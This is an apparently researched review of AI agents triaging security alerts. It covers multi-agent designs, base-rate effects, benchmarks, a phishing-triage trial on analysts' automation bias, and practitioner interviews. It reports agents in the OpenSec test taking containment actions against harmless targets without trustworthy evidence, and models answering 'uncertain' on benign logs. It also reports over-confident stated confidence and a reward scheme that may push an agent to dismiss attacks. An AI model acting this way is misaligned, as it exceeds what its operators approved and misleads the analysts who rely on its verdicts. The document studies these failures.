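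1. An agent called the Strategist decides what evidence it needs. An ordinary program runs the searches, up to five per round, and adds the results to a ledger that keeps every entry. Empty searches go into the ledger too, and the Strategist has to treat them as gaps unless they support a harmless explanation.
2. The Strategist commits itself to a verdict, citing entries in the ledger and stating its confidence.
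3. A separate agent, the Adversary, receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It points out evidence that contradicts the verdict or names evidence that is missing. It may also find little wrong.
4. A third agent, the Judge, weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence. Escalation requires concrete evidence of malicious activity. Dismissal requires either a positive explanation of why the activity is harmless or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing the alert.
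5. If important evidence is missing, the Judge can order another round and specify what to look for. It must decide by the end of the third.

On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed seven of the attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the true share of attacks. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.958, compared with 0.744 for Direct-Prompt. Its precision of 94.8% implies 12 false escalations among the 1,022 benign alerts. It searched about twice as much before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

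One published transcript shows an over-confident escalation. An employee's account had logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes from an address inside the company. The Strategist attributed the logins to an attacker's script, with a stated confidence of 95%. The Adversary's counter-argument was that no login had failed, none had come from outside the company, and a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

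The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly stopping the escalation of a benign alert. Without those corrections there would have been 43 false escalations instead of 12. This is good evidence that review by a separate agent can reduce over-escalation, even though self-review increased it.

It does not explain why AIDA missed so few attacks, because the Judge never overturned a dismissal. The Judge also never requested a second round when the agents ran on GPT-4.1. Most of the improvement must have come earlier, from the Strategist. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone reached an F1 score of 0.917, against 0.952 for the full system, and the difference was not statistically significant. Removing only the Adversary made almost no difference, but false escalations rose from one to nine when the Adversary made the final decision instead of the Judge.

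The Strategist's instructions state that a missed attack is much worse than a false escalation, and that the alert's own text may be the only evidence of a scan or probe. That advice suits this test's attacks very well. Tsegai and colleagues also adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. A simpler agent with the same advice might have done nearly as well for much less than the 11 cents or so that AIDA costs per alert.

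AIDA still performed well on a second recording, in which the attacks were different and made up about 6% of alerts. It caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated two of the 317 benign ones. Both recordings come from the same family of datasets, so AIDA still needs to be tested on alerts from an unrelated organisation.

### The same agents in a realistic queue

The table below applies the base-rate formula to each method's error rates for the invented centre, which receives 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them from attacks. The daily figures are calculated, not measured, and some counts in the first two columns are worked out from published scores.

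| Method | Attack alerts caught (of 225) | Benign alerts escalated (of 1,022) | Real escalations a day | False escalations a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 134 | 1 | 6.0 | 10 | 38% |
| ReAct | 109 | 15 | 4.8 | 147 | 3.2% |
| Self-Consistency | 103 | 3 | 4.6 | 29 | 14% |
| Self-Refine | 110 | 65 | 4.9 | 635 | 0.8% |
| CoVe | 67 | 69 | 3.0 | 674 | 0.4% |
| AIDA | 218 | 12 | 9.7 | 117 | 7.6% |

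AIDA's precision drops from 94.8% to roughly 8%. Self-Refine and CoVe would miss at least half of the attacks and send analysts more than 600 false escalations a day. An agent can therefore both dismiss too many attacks and escalate too many harmless alerts, and a test with a high proportion of attacks will make the false escalations look like a minor problem.

The comparison between AIDA and Direct-Prompt also changes. In the test, AIDA caught 84 more attack alerts and produced only 11 more false escalations, which is clearly worthwhile. In the invented centre, it would catch 3.7 more attacks a day and produce 107 more false escalations, about 29 for each extra attack. That is still worthwhile if a missed attack is more than 29 times as bad as a false escalation, as it often will be. But the centre's four analysts have time for only 90 of AIDA's 127 daily escalations. If they chose at random,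 they would reach 6.9 real attacks, not many more than the six in Direct-Prompt's much shorter queue.

These daily figures are rough because they are based on small counts. Sampling error alone means AIDA's precision could be anywhere from about 5% to 13%, and Direct-Prompt's 38% depends on a single false escalation. The figures also depend on the mix of benign alerts. More than 40% of those in the sample were successful mail logins, and another organisation's benign alerts could be easier or harder to recognise.

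### Tests that found over-escalation

The choice of model can reverse the direction of the errors. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five openly available models on the 300-alert sample. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, AIDA caught all 54 attacks but escalated about 31 of the 246 benign alerts. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and the same instructions, it escalated far fewer benign alerts but dismissed 39% of the attacks.

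*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread between models. Its test, SIABench, gives an agent an alert and the recorded network traffic behind it, so the agent has less to find for itself than in ALERT-BENCH. SIABench used 135 alerts from two public datasets, 80 of them benign.

| Model | Attack alerts dismissed (of 55) | Benign alerts escalated (of 80) |
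|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 34 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small and older model, escalated more than two-fifths of the benign alerts. A centre that chose it to save money would get the false escalations that worry critics of triage agents. GPT-5 made no false escalations, which is impressive, but the test included only 80 benign alerts. An agent that wrongly escalates 3.7% of benign alerts would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. At that rate, the invented centre would receive about 370 false escalations a day.

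Some agents avoid wrong verdicts by declining to give a verdict. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave four small models a vague alert, "Suspicious behaviour", and one of two sets of server logs, each covering half an hour. One set showed an attacker trying to guess passwords, and in the other nothing was wrong. Each model ran 100 times on each set and could answer malicious, benign or uncertain.

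Only two of the 400 runs on the harmless logs ended in a verdict of malicious, but 172 ended in uncertain, including all 100 by GPT-5-mini. Uncertain alerts still go to a person, so the models in effect escalated 43.5% of the runs. Eilertsen and colleagues defend this caution because they consider uncertainty better than a wrong verdict. An "uncertain" verdict does avoid over-confidence, but it doesn't reduce analysts' work. The runs were repeats of just two cases, so the percentages show how consistent the models were, and they might be quite different for another pair of cases.

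*CORTEX*, which used investigations from working security centres, reported higher error rates than the best results on public datasets. A single agent with search tools had a false-positive rate of 24.9%. The multi-agent system cut this to 14.2%, even though it escalates whenever any one line of investigation does, but it took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for the single agent. If the rate is the share of benign alerts that the system escalates, the invented centre would get about 1,400 false escalations a day from the multi-agent system. The definition is unclear, however, because the paper describes the rate as "computed on non-actionable predictions", which sounds more like a count of wrong dismissals. The paper gives no separate figure for recall, so readers cannot tell how many attacks the system missed. Several of its authors work for the security company Fluency.

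*Prompting the Priorities* (2025) tested language models on a related task, deciding how urgently an organisation should deal with software vulnerabilities. Here too, all the models tended to choose a more urgent category than the correct one. The paper suggests that models may have learned to err on the side of caution, or that their training data over-represents serious vulnerabilities. Either could also affect triage, but these results don't show that it does.

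### When agents can act as well as escalate

The most striking evidence of agents doing too much comes from *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), which tested containment by simulating an attack that begins with a phishing email and ends with an attempt to steal data. An agent had 15 steps to read logs and emails, isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts while a simulated attacker kept advancing.

Four leading models each went through 40 episodes. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5% of them, DeepSeek 3.2 in 65%, Gemini 3 in 57.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 45%. GPT-5.2 typically acted at the fourth step and Sonnet 4.5 at around the eleventh. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat correctly, but they also contained harmless targets. They took between 46% and 62% of their containment actions without first obtaining trustworthy evidence about the target.

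The 82.5% figure is the share of episodes with at least one wrong action, not a false-escalation rate. Every episode contained a real attack, so the test cannot show how often a model would lock accounts when there was no attack. Correct actions outnumbered wrong ones by more than two to one. The instructions also listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use the tools. Barnes calls this a calibration problem but means restraint in acting, since the test did not compare stated probabilities with outcomes.

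Still, a model can be very good at finding attacks and bad at leaving harmless activity alone, so a high detection score is a poor reason to let it act without approval.

### A newer model, and errors that come from training

Google's Gemini 4 is the newest model in any of these tests. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested it on alerts from a simulated 200-person company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. Over a day and a half, other software combined weak signals into 114 alerts, and Gemini 4 then decided which of them analysts should see.

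Gemini 4 cut false alerts by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to 3.3. But it also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack. One attack can raise several alerts, so closing one did not always hide the attack. Even so, 12 of the 39 attacks that had reached Gemini 4 disappeared from the analysts' queue. For Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a smaller Google model, 17 disappeared. As in ALERT-BENCH, the main failure was wrongly dismissing alerts.

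Gemini 4 did better when it had less discretion. In Canale's full system, fixed rules send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close others only if it states at least 90% confidence. In three simulated periods, 25 attacks depended on the model's verdict and it missed none, but in three new periods it missed four. The simulation contained about 49 attacks a day, far more than any real company of 200 people would face, so its precision figures have the same weakness as those from ALERT-BENCH.

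Canale also trained a small model for triage by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives points for good answers. Sending an alert to an analyst earned half a point if the alert was an attack and nothing if it was benign. Closing an alert earned one point if it was benign and lost one point if it was an attack. For an alert with probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* points on average and sending it to an analyst earns 0.5*p*, so closing earns more whenever *p* is below 0.4.

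A 40% threshold implies that a missed attack is only 1.5 times as bad as a false escalation. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from types of attack it had never seen. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs. Canale suspects that the points system caused the increase but could not confirm it, and making the penalty for missed attacks five times as large gave mixed results. If so, a developer could unintentionally make an agent escalate or dismiss too many alerts.

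### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

Error counts alone cannot show whether an agent is over-confident. Canale also checked stated confidence using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and an agent that always states 50% scores 0.25.

Gemini 3.1 flash-lite scored 0.25, so its confidence figures were no more useful on this measure than a constant answer of 50%. Gemini 4 did better, at 0.18, but that score does not show whether it was over-confident. An agent would score 0.18 if it always gave 76% confidence and was right 76% of the time, which is perfect calibration, but also if it always gave 90% and was right only 79% of the time. To distinguish these cases, one would need to know how often verdicts at each level of confidence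 were correct, preferably with escalations and dismissals counted separately.

The small models that Canale trained stated 90% confidence in every verdict because every example in their training data did. The rule that let them close alerts only at 90% confidence therefore never prevented them from closing one. When one of these models replaced Gemini 4 in the full system, it missed 15 of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it. Canale recommends leaving stated confidence out of the training examples and calculating it separately from the probability that the model assigns to its verdict, adjusted using alerts the model has not seen. He has not yet tested this.

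## What controlled experiments with analysts found

The harm from a wrong verdict often depends on how the analyst who reads it responds. Researchers can measure this by randomly assigning some analysts to see an agent's verdicts and others to judge the same cases alone. A Microsoft trial of this kind suggests that analysts rely heavily on an agent's verdict that a case is harmless, but it doesn't show whether they also accept its false alarms. Other experiments have varied the AI's explanations, how many alerts are false and how rare attacks are.

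### Microsoft's phishing trial

Companies often ask staff to report suspected phishing emails. Someone in the SOC then judges each report, and most of the emails turn out to be harmless. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how Microsoft's agent for this job changes the work of professional analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company had an interest in the result, but the paper gives enough detail to check several of its claims.

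Bono drew 93 emails at random from those that Microsoft's own staff had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious. Each of 167 analysts from outside the company then sorted a queue of 25 emails into malicious and benign, using screenshots, the source text, lists of links and safe copies of attachments. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- 52 controls saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
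- 56 informed analysts saw the agent's verdict on each email and its written reasons. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- 59 "blind" analysts had the same order as the informed group, but nobody told them that an agent had set it, and they saw no verdicts.

The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted mistakes for people to catch by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible explanations taken from other emails. For example, Bono paired a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 with the agent's reasons for clearing a harmless email from Microsoft 365. Each queue of 25 emails had 23 correct verdicts (four malicious and 19 benign) and two wrong ones, a false escalation (a benign email called malicious) and a wrong dismissal (a malicious email called benign).

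The informed analysts received a notice that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and about 95% of its benign verdicts were correct. These rates matched the queue exactly, where four out of five malicious verdicts and 19 out of 20 benign ones were correct. The trial therefore can't show what happens when an agent overstates its reliability. The agent's written reasons did sound very confident, though, and in one published example it asserts that every indicator points to real phishing.

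Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a benign one. Calling an email malicious therefore earned more points on average whenever the chance that it was malicious was above 20%. Bono ranked the analysts on speed and accuracy combined, and paid those who took part in good faith between $35 and $85.

### Whether analysts rubber-stamp the verdicts

The table shows how often the analysts' verdicts matched the agent's. Analysts in the control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so their figures show how often people reach the same verdict unaided. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if seeing the agent's verdict had no effect.

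| Agent's verdict | Informed analysts who reached the same verdict | Controls who reached the same verdict | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Malicious, wrongly | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Benign, correctly | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Benign, wrongly | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

When the agent wrongly called malicious emails benign, informed analysts missed 46% of them, while controls missed 17% of similar emails. This is the omission error of automation bias, and it happened even though these analysts knew that about one in 20 benign verdicts was wrong.

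The two groups differed by only six points on false escalations, and Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. That is right in the crudest sense, because the informed analysts were evidently making up their own minds. They overruled 12% of the agent's correct malicious verdicts. Going by the published averages, they also took roughly as long over the queue as the controls, and scored about 33 of the 40 possible points to the controls' 29 or so. Accepting all 25 verdicts unread would have earned a higher score, 35, and taken almost no time.

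But an analyst can read an email carefully and still give too much weight to the agent's opinion, and the trial is too small to rule that out. Each person saw only one false escalation, so the comparison is based on 56 decisions in one group and 52 in the other. The 95% interval around the six-point difference runs from −13 to +25 points, so seeing the verdict might have made analysts slightly more sceptical or far more likely to believe a false alarm. Bono would have needed about 1,100 analysts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of six points.

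Whether the two kinds of error affected analysts differently is uncertain for the same reason. The agent's wrong "benign" verdicts shifted decisions by 29 points and its wrong "malicious" verdicts by six, but the 23-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 25 points. If the difference is real, it may be because the notice led analysts to expect fewer mistakes among the benign verdicts. Analysts who adjust their trust to a stated accuracy would also trust the agent too much if that figure were too high, but the trial did not test this.

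Bono's other evidence is that informed analysts spent 53% longer than controls on malicious emails. The paper gives the averages as 2.8 and 1.9 seconds, but these look like minutes. Five malicious emails at 2.8 and 20 benign ones at 1.8 add up to 50, close to the 50.5 in the paper's column for the full set, and nobody could open a folder and read an email in two seconds. The comparison is also unfair because informed analysts met four of their five malicious emails at the start, when the task was new to them, while controls met theirs at random points. The blind analysts would have been a better comparison because they had the same order as the informed ones, but the paper doesn't give their times.

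Participants in both groups failed to catch about half of the false escalations, however much the AI's verdict influenced them. Controls also called 35% of the ordinary benign emails malicious without any AI prompting. The pay scheme encouraged this caution, as real security work does. Analysts do catch some false alarms on the job. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a working centre where analysts closed as benign seven tickets that an AI assistant had drafted as malicious, though only one was a clear mistake by the assistant.

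### Hiding the emails that the agent clears

In the trial's headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as controls. Bono calculated this figure based on how the product works outside the trial, where it closes every email the agent calls benign and analysts see only those it flags as malicious (the "resolve-benign" protocol). In the trial, informed analysts judged all 25 emails, and Bono then worked out their speed as though they had seen only the flagged ones.

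Hiding the benign emails accounted for 83% of the gain, and seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations for the other 17%. Bono separated the two effects by running the same calculation for the blind analysts. They saw no verdicts or explanations, so any improvement had to come from the shorter queue.

Most of the gain follows from the base rate. With 11 malicious emails among 93, a person who reads everything opens about 8.5 emails for each malicious one. If a faultless agent removes the benign emails first, every email the person opens is malicious. The gain shrinks as the agent gets worse or attacks become more common. Bono calculated that it falls to 3.1 times for an agent with 80% precision and recall and a queue in which 20% of emails are malicious.

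The same practice explains much of the reported improvement in accuracy. Precision on the original emails rose from 42% to 100%, but this was guaranteed because analysts saw only the emails the agent had flagged, and none of those were false alarms. Recall rose from 79% to 88%.

Hiding emails looks less attractive when the planted mistakes are included. Precision still doubled, to 88%, but recall was 70%, compared with 79% for the controls. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates that recall fell by four points, which is not statistically significant. Bono argues that analysts gain little from reading the emails the agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with it. Yet the informed analysts caught 54% of the planted wrong dismissals, and they would have caught none under the product's normal practice.

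Whether that is worth doing depends on how long it takes. On the published averages, analysts spent roughly 14 minutes on the five flagged emails and found 3.5 malicious ones, or one every four minutes. They spent about 36 minutes on the other 20 and found 0.5, or one every 67 minutes. Stopping a serious attack might be worth an hour of an analyst's time, but every queue in the trial contained one planted wrong dismissal. If the agent wrongly dismissed fewer emails, each one would take longer to find.

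A centre could instead check a sample of the cleared emails. The controls caught 83% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, which suggests giving the sample to someone who cannot see the agent's verdict. That person would probably also raise many false alarms, as the controls did.

The trial offers some reassurance about volume, since an agent that hides most of a queue spares analysts much of the reading. It cannot show whether false escalations wear analysts down, because each analyst worked through only one queue and every queue had the same number of emails and the same number of false escalations. The queue took the informed group about 50 minutes on average and the controls about 57.

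### Explanations and confidence bars

Bono gave all the informed analysts the same kind of explanation. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four kinds on a mock-up of a SIEM. Rajhans manages software engineers at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The 24 participants, half of them security analysts and half graduate students, each judged 16 alerts, four with each kind of explanation. Every alert came with a recommendation from an AI and one of the following:

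- a bar showing the AI's confidence;
- two or three sentences of written reasons;
- a "what if" panel showing what would change the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats;
- a confidence bar with written reasons that the participant could choose to open.

| Average result | Confidence bar | Written reasons | "What if" panel | Bar with optional reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
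| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Reported trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading the explanation | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

People did worst with the confidence bar alone, and 42% of them said they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details. The "what if" panel improved accuracy but also led to the highest workload. Adding optional reasons to the bar gave the best average accuracy with less effort, though the difference in accuracy from the panel was not statistically significant.

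The study doesn't show that a bare confidence figure weakens judgement. Everyone saw an AI recommendation with some explanation on every alert, so the results can't show whether people would have done better or worse with no confidence bar, or with no AI. Rajhans also didn't separate the alerts on which the AI was wrong, so participants may have scored 82% because they caught more of its mistakes or because they followed more of its good advice.

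Rajhans labels the trust scores "trust calibration", but they come from a questionnaire about how much people trust the system. A score of 77.9 means that people trusted it more, and they might have trusted it too much. Rajhans also describes the changes of mind as justified, but the study counted any change after reading the explanation, including one from right to wrong.

Rajhans also reports, without giving figures, that novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, which is the danger with a fluent triage agent. The paper advises against simple "high risk" and "low risk" labels because, it says, they led people to accept or reject advice too soon. The experiment deliberately left out such labels, so this recommendation needs other evidence. Rajhans calls all the recommendations preliminary because of the small sample. Participants also spent only about 20 seconds on each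 decision, which is very different from conducting an investigation.

### Confident advice outside security

Experiments that vary an AI's stated confidence and measure how analysts respond are hard to find. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* describes research on trust in security operations as limited, and Chowdhury and Tanvir left such experiments for future work. The experiments below come from medicine, diet and general knowledge, so they can only suggest how security analysts would respond.

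In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed a series of 30 synthetic patients. For each patient, a doctor chose a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's suggestion with a confidence figure, and could then switch. The doctor then learned the correct answer and rated how much they trusted the AI. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. Doctors with little trust also erred, rejecting 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

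The AI in the doctors' study was perfectly calibrated by design. Doctors who trusted it still accepted about a quarter of its mistakes, so calibrating a triage agent's confidence figures may not be enough to stop people believing its errors. However, trust was not assigned at random, and doctors who felt less able to judge a case might have both trusted the AI more and been worse at recognising its mistakes.

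Srinivasan and Thomason showed people reasons the AI might be wrong when their trust in it was high, and reasons supporting its advice when their trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance, which includes both accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, by up to 38%. Forcing people to pause before deciding reduced over-reliance but didn't help those who trusted the AI too little.

Some lay people in the same research answered science questions with an over-confident AI. Its stated confidence would have averaged about 72%, and it was right 64% of the time. That eight-point gap is much smaller than the 70-point gap of the invented agent, which labels its escalations 90% likely to be malicious when only 20% are. An experiment with the smaller gap could miss an effect that appears at the larger one. Analysts might also notice a 70-point gap and stop reading the figure.

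In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people changed 94 of their 203 correct answers to wrong ones (46%) and only 19 of their 283 wrong answers to correct ones (7%). Wrong suggestions therefore left people less accurate than they had been alone.

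Participants then answered each question a third time with one of six aids. Accuracy rose significantly (p = 0.004) for the 18 people who saw confidence levels. This is some evidence that displaying confidence helps, but the AI was right on 77% of questions, so anything that made people more willing to follow it would have raised their overall accuracy, even if they also followed more of its mistakes. Extra time to think may also have helped, because participants always gave the aided answer last.

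Many proposals for triage agents depend on sending a case to a person when the AI is unsure. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested that idea on questions ranging from factual knowledge to detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly on its own. Handing questions to people based on confidence raised this to only 69.3%, partly because the model's confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong. People could also add little, because they were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

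Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not significant. Unlike in the meal experiment, the help did not make people less accurate where the model was wrong, perhaps because seeing two answers suggested to them that it might be mistaken. But it did not help them catch many of the model's mistakes either. Most participants were not experts, and a security analyst who knows the company's network may have more to add on alerts about it.

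### More false alarms in the same number of alerts

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* tested how false alarms affected volunteers, mostly recruited through computing mailing lists and security courses at an American university. They played junior analysts deciding whether to escalate each of 50 alerts about logins much like the payroll clerk's. In each alert, a user had signed in from two cities in less time than it would take to travel between them.

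The results cover 51 people in two groups. One group's 50 alerts included 25 real ones, and the other's included seven. The rest were false. A playbook explained how to recognise harmless cases, such as a login through a service that disguises the user's location. Nobody told the participants how reliable the alerts were or whether their answers were right.

| Result | Half of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
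|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Real attacks escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of escalations (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Minutes for the whole task (median) | 13.4 | 18.8 |

Base rates can account for the fall in precision, which the paper treats as a decline in performance. In the group with equal numbers of real and false alerts, the averages imply that people escalated 78% of attacks and about 28% of benign alerts. At those rates, precision would be 74% in their queue and 31% in the queue with more false alarms. The averages imply that the group with more false alarms escalated a slightly smaller share of its benign alerts, about 23%. Its members made more false escalations only because they had many more benign alerts to judge. The drop in precision therefore isn't evidence that false alarms weakened their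 judgement.

It is less certain whether they missed more attacks. The mean detection rate fell by nine points while the median rose by three, and neither group's typical member did badly. Because there were so few participants, and each member of one group saw only seven real attacks, the true change in the mean could be anything from a loss of about 21 points to a small gain.

The evidence for a slowdown is more convincing. Participants with more false alarms spent an average of 21.4 seconds on each alert, compared with 15.6 seconds in the other group. This suggests that many false alarms don't make people hurry or dismiss alerts unread, at least in the first 20 minutes. Participants may have been checking more carefully, and they may also have needed longer because harmless alerts are harder to settle than real ones, a possibility the paper leaves for further analysis. If the same slowdown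 affected the four analysts in the invented centre, they could investigate about 65 escalations a day instead of 90.

In an earlier experiment, described in the master's thesis *A Comparative Study of the Influence of Level of Automation* (Cooke, 2019), 172 psychology students looked for intrusions using a simulated detection system that was 60%, 80% or 95% reliable. Reliability had no detectable effect on their performance or their understanding of the situation, and neither did whether the system raised alarms freely or sparingly. The task may have failed to pick up the difference in reliability, since it would be surprising if professionals worked equally well with a tool that was wrong 5% of the time and one that was wrong 40% of the time.

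### When attacks are rare

Both of those experiments used far more attacks than most analysts see. Sawyer and Hancock's experiment, in which attacks succeeded more often when only 1% of emails were malicious, comes closer to a real queue, but its evidence is thin. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) reports that the participants were 30 undergraduates who had brief training and did not know how many attacks to expect. At the 1% rate, a set of 300 emails contained only three attacks.

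*A Controlled Experiment* suggests that the two findings are compatible if people start to miss attacks only when attacks are very rare. In its queue with more false alarms, 14% of the alerts were real. In the invented centre, 4.5% of the agent's escalations are real, a rate between those tested in the two experiments.

In *Characterizing Human Performance*, Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021) studied how the rarity of a target leads people to miss it. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and were interested in physical security, such as guarding a fence. In their basic experiment, people spent about two hours searching 1,000 pictures for a letter T among Ls. Depending on the group, 500, 100, ten or one of the pictures contained a T. The researchers measured how well people could tell pictures with a T from those without and, separately, how inclined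 they were to answer "no threat" when in doubt.

Speed and colleagues then repeated the design with video clips from alarms at an imaginary facility, most of them set off by birds, weather or animals. Only 12 people took part, none of them recruited as security professionals, and the attackers proved too easy to spot. Even so, the researchers report that participants leaned towards "no threat" as attacks became rarer, as the researchers had expected. An analyst with this bias can still recognise an attack but needs more evidence before calling it one. Someone who had stopped believing an agent's escalations would behave the same way, but rarity alone might cause this behaviour without any loss of trust in the tool.

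The alerts analysts have seen before may also affect their judgement. *A Controlled Experiment* describes a study by Dutt and colleagues (2012) in which people trained on simulated alerts before judging a new set, 32% of which were real. Those who had trained with 52% real alerts caught more of the attacks in the new set, and raised fewer false alarms, than those who had trained with 12%. This casts some doubt on the suggestion by Roden and colleagues that seeing many false alarms helps analysts recognise abnormal activity. If the result also holds in working centres, an agent that correctly closed benign alerts would give junior analysts better practice, provided they still saw plenty of real attacks.

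## What analysts report and what records from working centres show

Most of the experiments lasted no more than an hour or two, but an analyst may work with a triage agent for years. Evidence about slow changes in judgement therefore has to come from people who use AI at work and from records of that use. Practitioners said in interviews that they worry a great deal about trusting AI too much and missing an attack, and many would accept more false alarms to avoid this. The available records mostly cover analysts using AI to explain commands and write text, so they provide little evidence of how people treat an agent's verdicts.

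### Interviews in 17 organisations

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or heads of security, and three red teamers, who test defences by imitating attackers. The researchers found ten participants through their own contacts, nine through LinkedIn and six through other participants. Everyone had to work in a SOC and have used a language model. Participants were unpaid, so people with an interest in AI were probably more likely to take part.

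The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants listed possible uses of language models in a SOC, placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against their own design. Finally, they rated five risks presented by the researchers: false or invented output, bias, performance that drifts over time, data leaks and over-reliance.

Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because participants expected it to lead to missed attacks. But excessive escalation was not on the list, so the ratings can't show that practitioners fear over-reliance more than overload. The researchers also told participants that over-reliance meant excessive dependence that may reduce necessary oversight, which may have made it sound serious from the start.

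Thurner and colleagues labelled each claim "experience-based" if the participant had seen it in practice and "envisioned" if not. In their summary tables, one person's experience is enough to mark a whole topic as experience-based, even if everyone else was speculating. The conference's reviewers objected that this could make a problem look better supported by experience than it is. The individual accounts are therefore more informative than the tables.

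Two of these accounts come from the same SOC manager in the United States. In the one based on experience, a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft, and the model had no information that the company had scheduled them. This is a clear case of repeated false escalation, but the manager gave no figures and did not describe how analysts reacted.

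The manager also predicted that people who find AI works in their private lives will begin to trust it at work too. One day they skip a review because that is easier, then they skip another, and eventually the model is making more and more of the decisions "and we are not even noticing it". This is plausible, but if it is right, interviews are a poor way to detect the problem, because people cannot report a change they haven't noticed.

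A few participants gave more direct evidence when they admitted that they did not always check a model's output. Thurner and colleagues don't specify which tasks this involved, and the participants' established uses were mostly writing and summarising. Someone who sends out an unchecked summary might still check a model's verdict that an alert is harmless.

### Why people might stop checking

Thurner and colleagues drew seven human factors from the interviews that could lead to over-reliance:

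| Factor | How it could lead to over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less about a subject trust the AI's suggestions more than senior colleagues do |
| Familiarisation | Constant use leaves people less able to check the work independently |
| Normalisation | Growing trust gradually turns into uncritical acceptance |
| Time pressure | Busy analysts accept the output as a shortcut |
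| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted analysts have less mental energy for critical evaluation |
| Presentation bias | The AI can give a coherent, convincing explanation of a wrong answer |
| Identification | Analysts who share a decision with an AI feel less responsible for it |

An agent that escalates too much could leave analysts so tired and short of time that they start accepting verdicts they would have checked in a quieter week. If so, cutting the number of escalations would also reduce over-reliance on the agent.

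Presentation bias is the closest of the seven to the claim about over-confidence. Many participants wanted models to give reasons and sources so that they could check them, but one engineer pointed out that a model's explanation can be persuasive even when the model is wrong. The phishing trial gives this concern some support, because analysts missed more attacks after reading plausible reasons for dismissing them.

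Lack of expertise makes it harder to decide who should use these tools. Participants often described language models as most helpful to junior staff, but some thought only experts could reliably spot the models' errors. The staff who benefit most may therefore be the least able to tell when a model is wrong. The interviews record what people believe leads to over-reliance, so they can't show how much any of the seven factors matters in practice.

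### Asking for more false alarms

Most participants thought language models should lean towards false positives. They reasoned that a person can check a false escalation and discard it, while a missed attack could end with ransomware encrypting the organisation's files. One head of security described how worries had changed: "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

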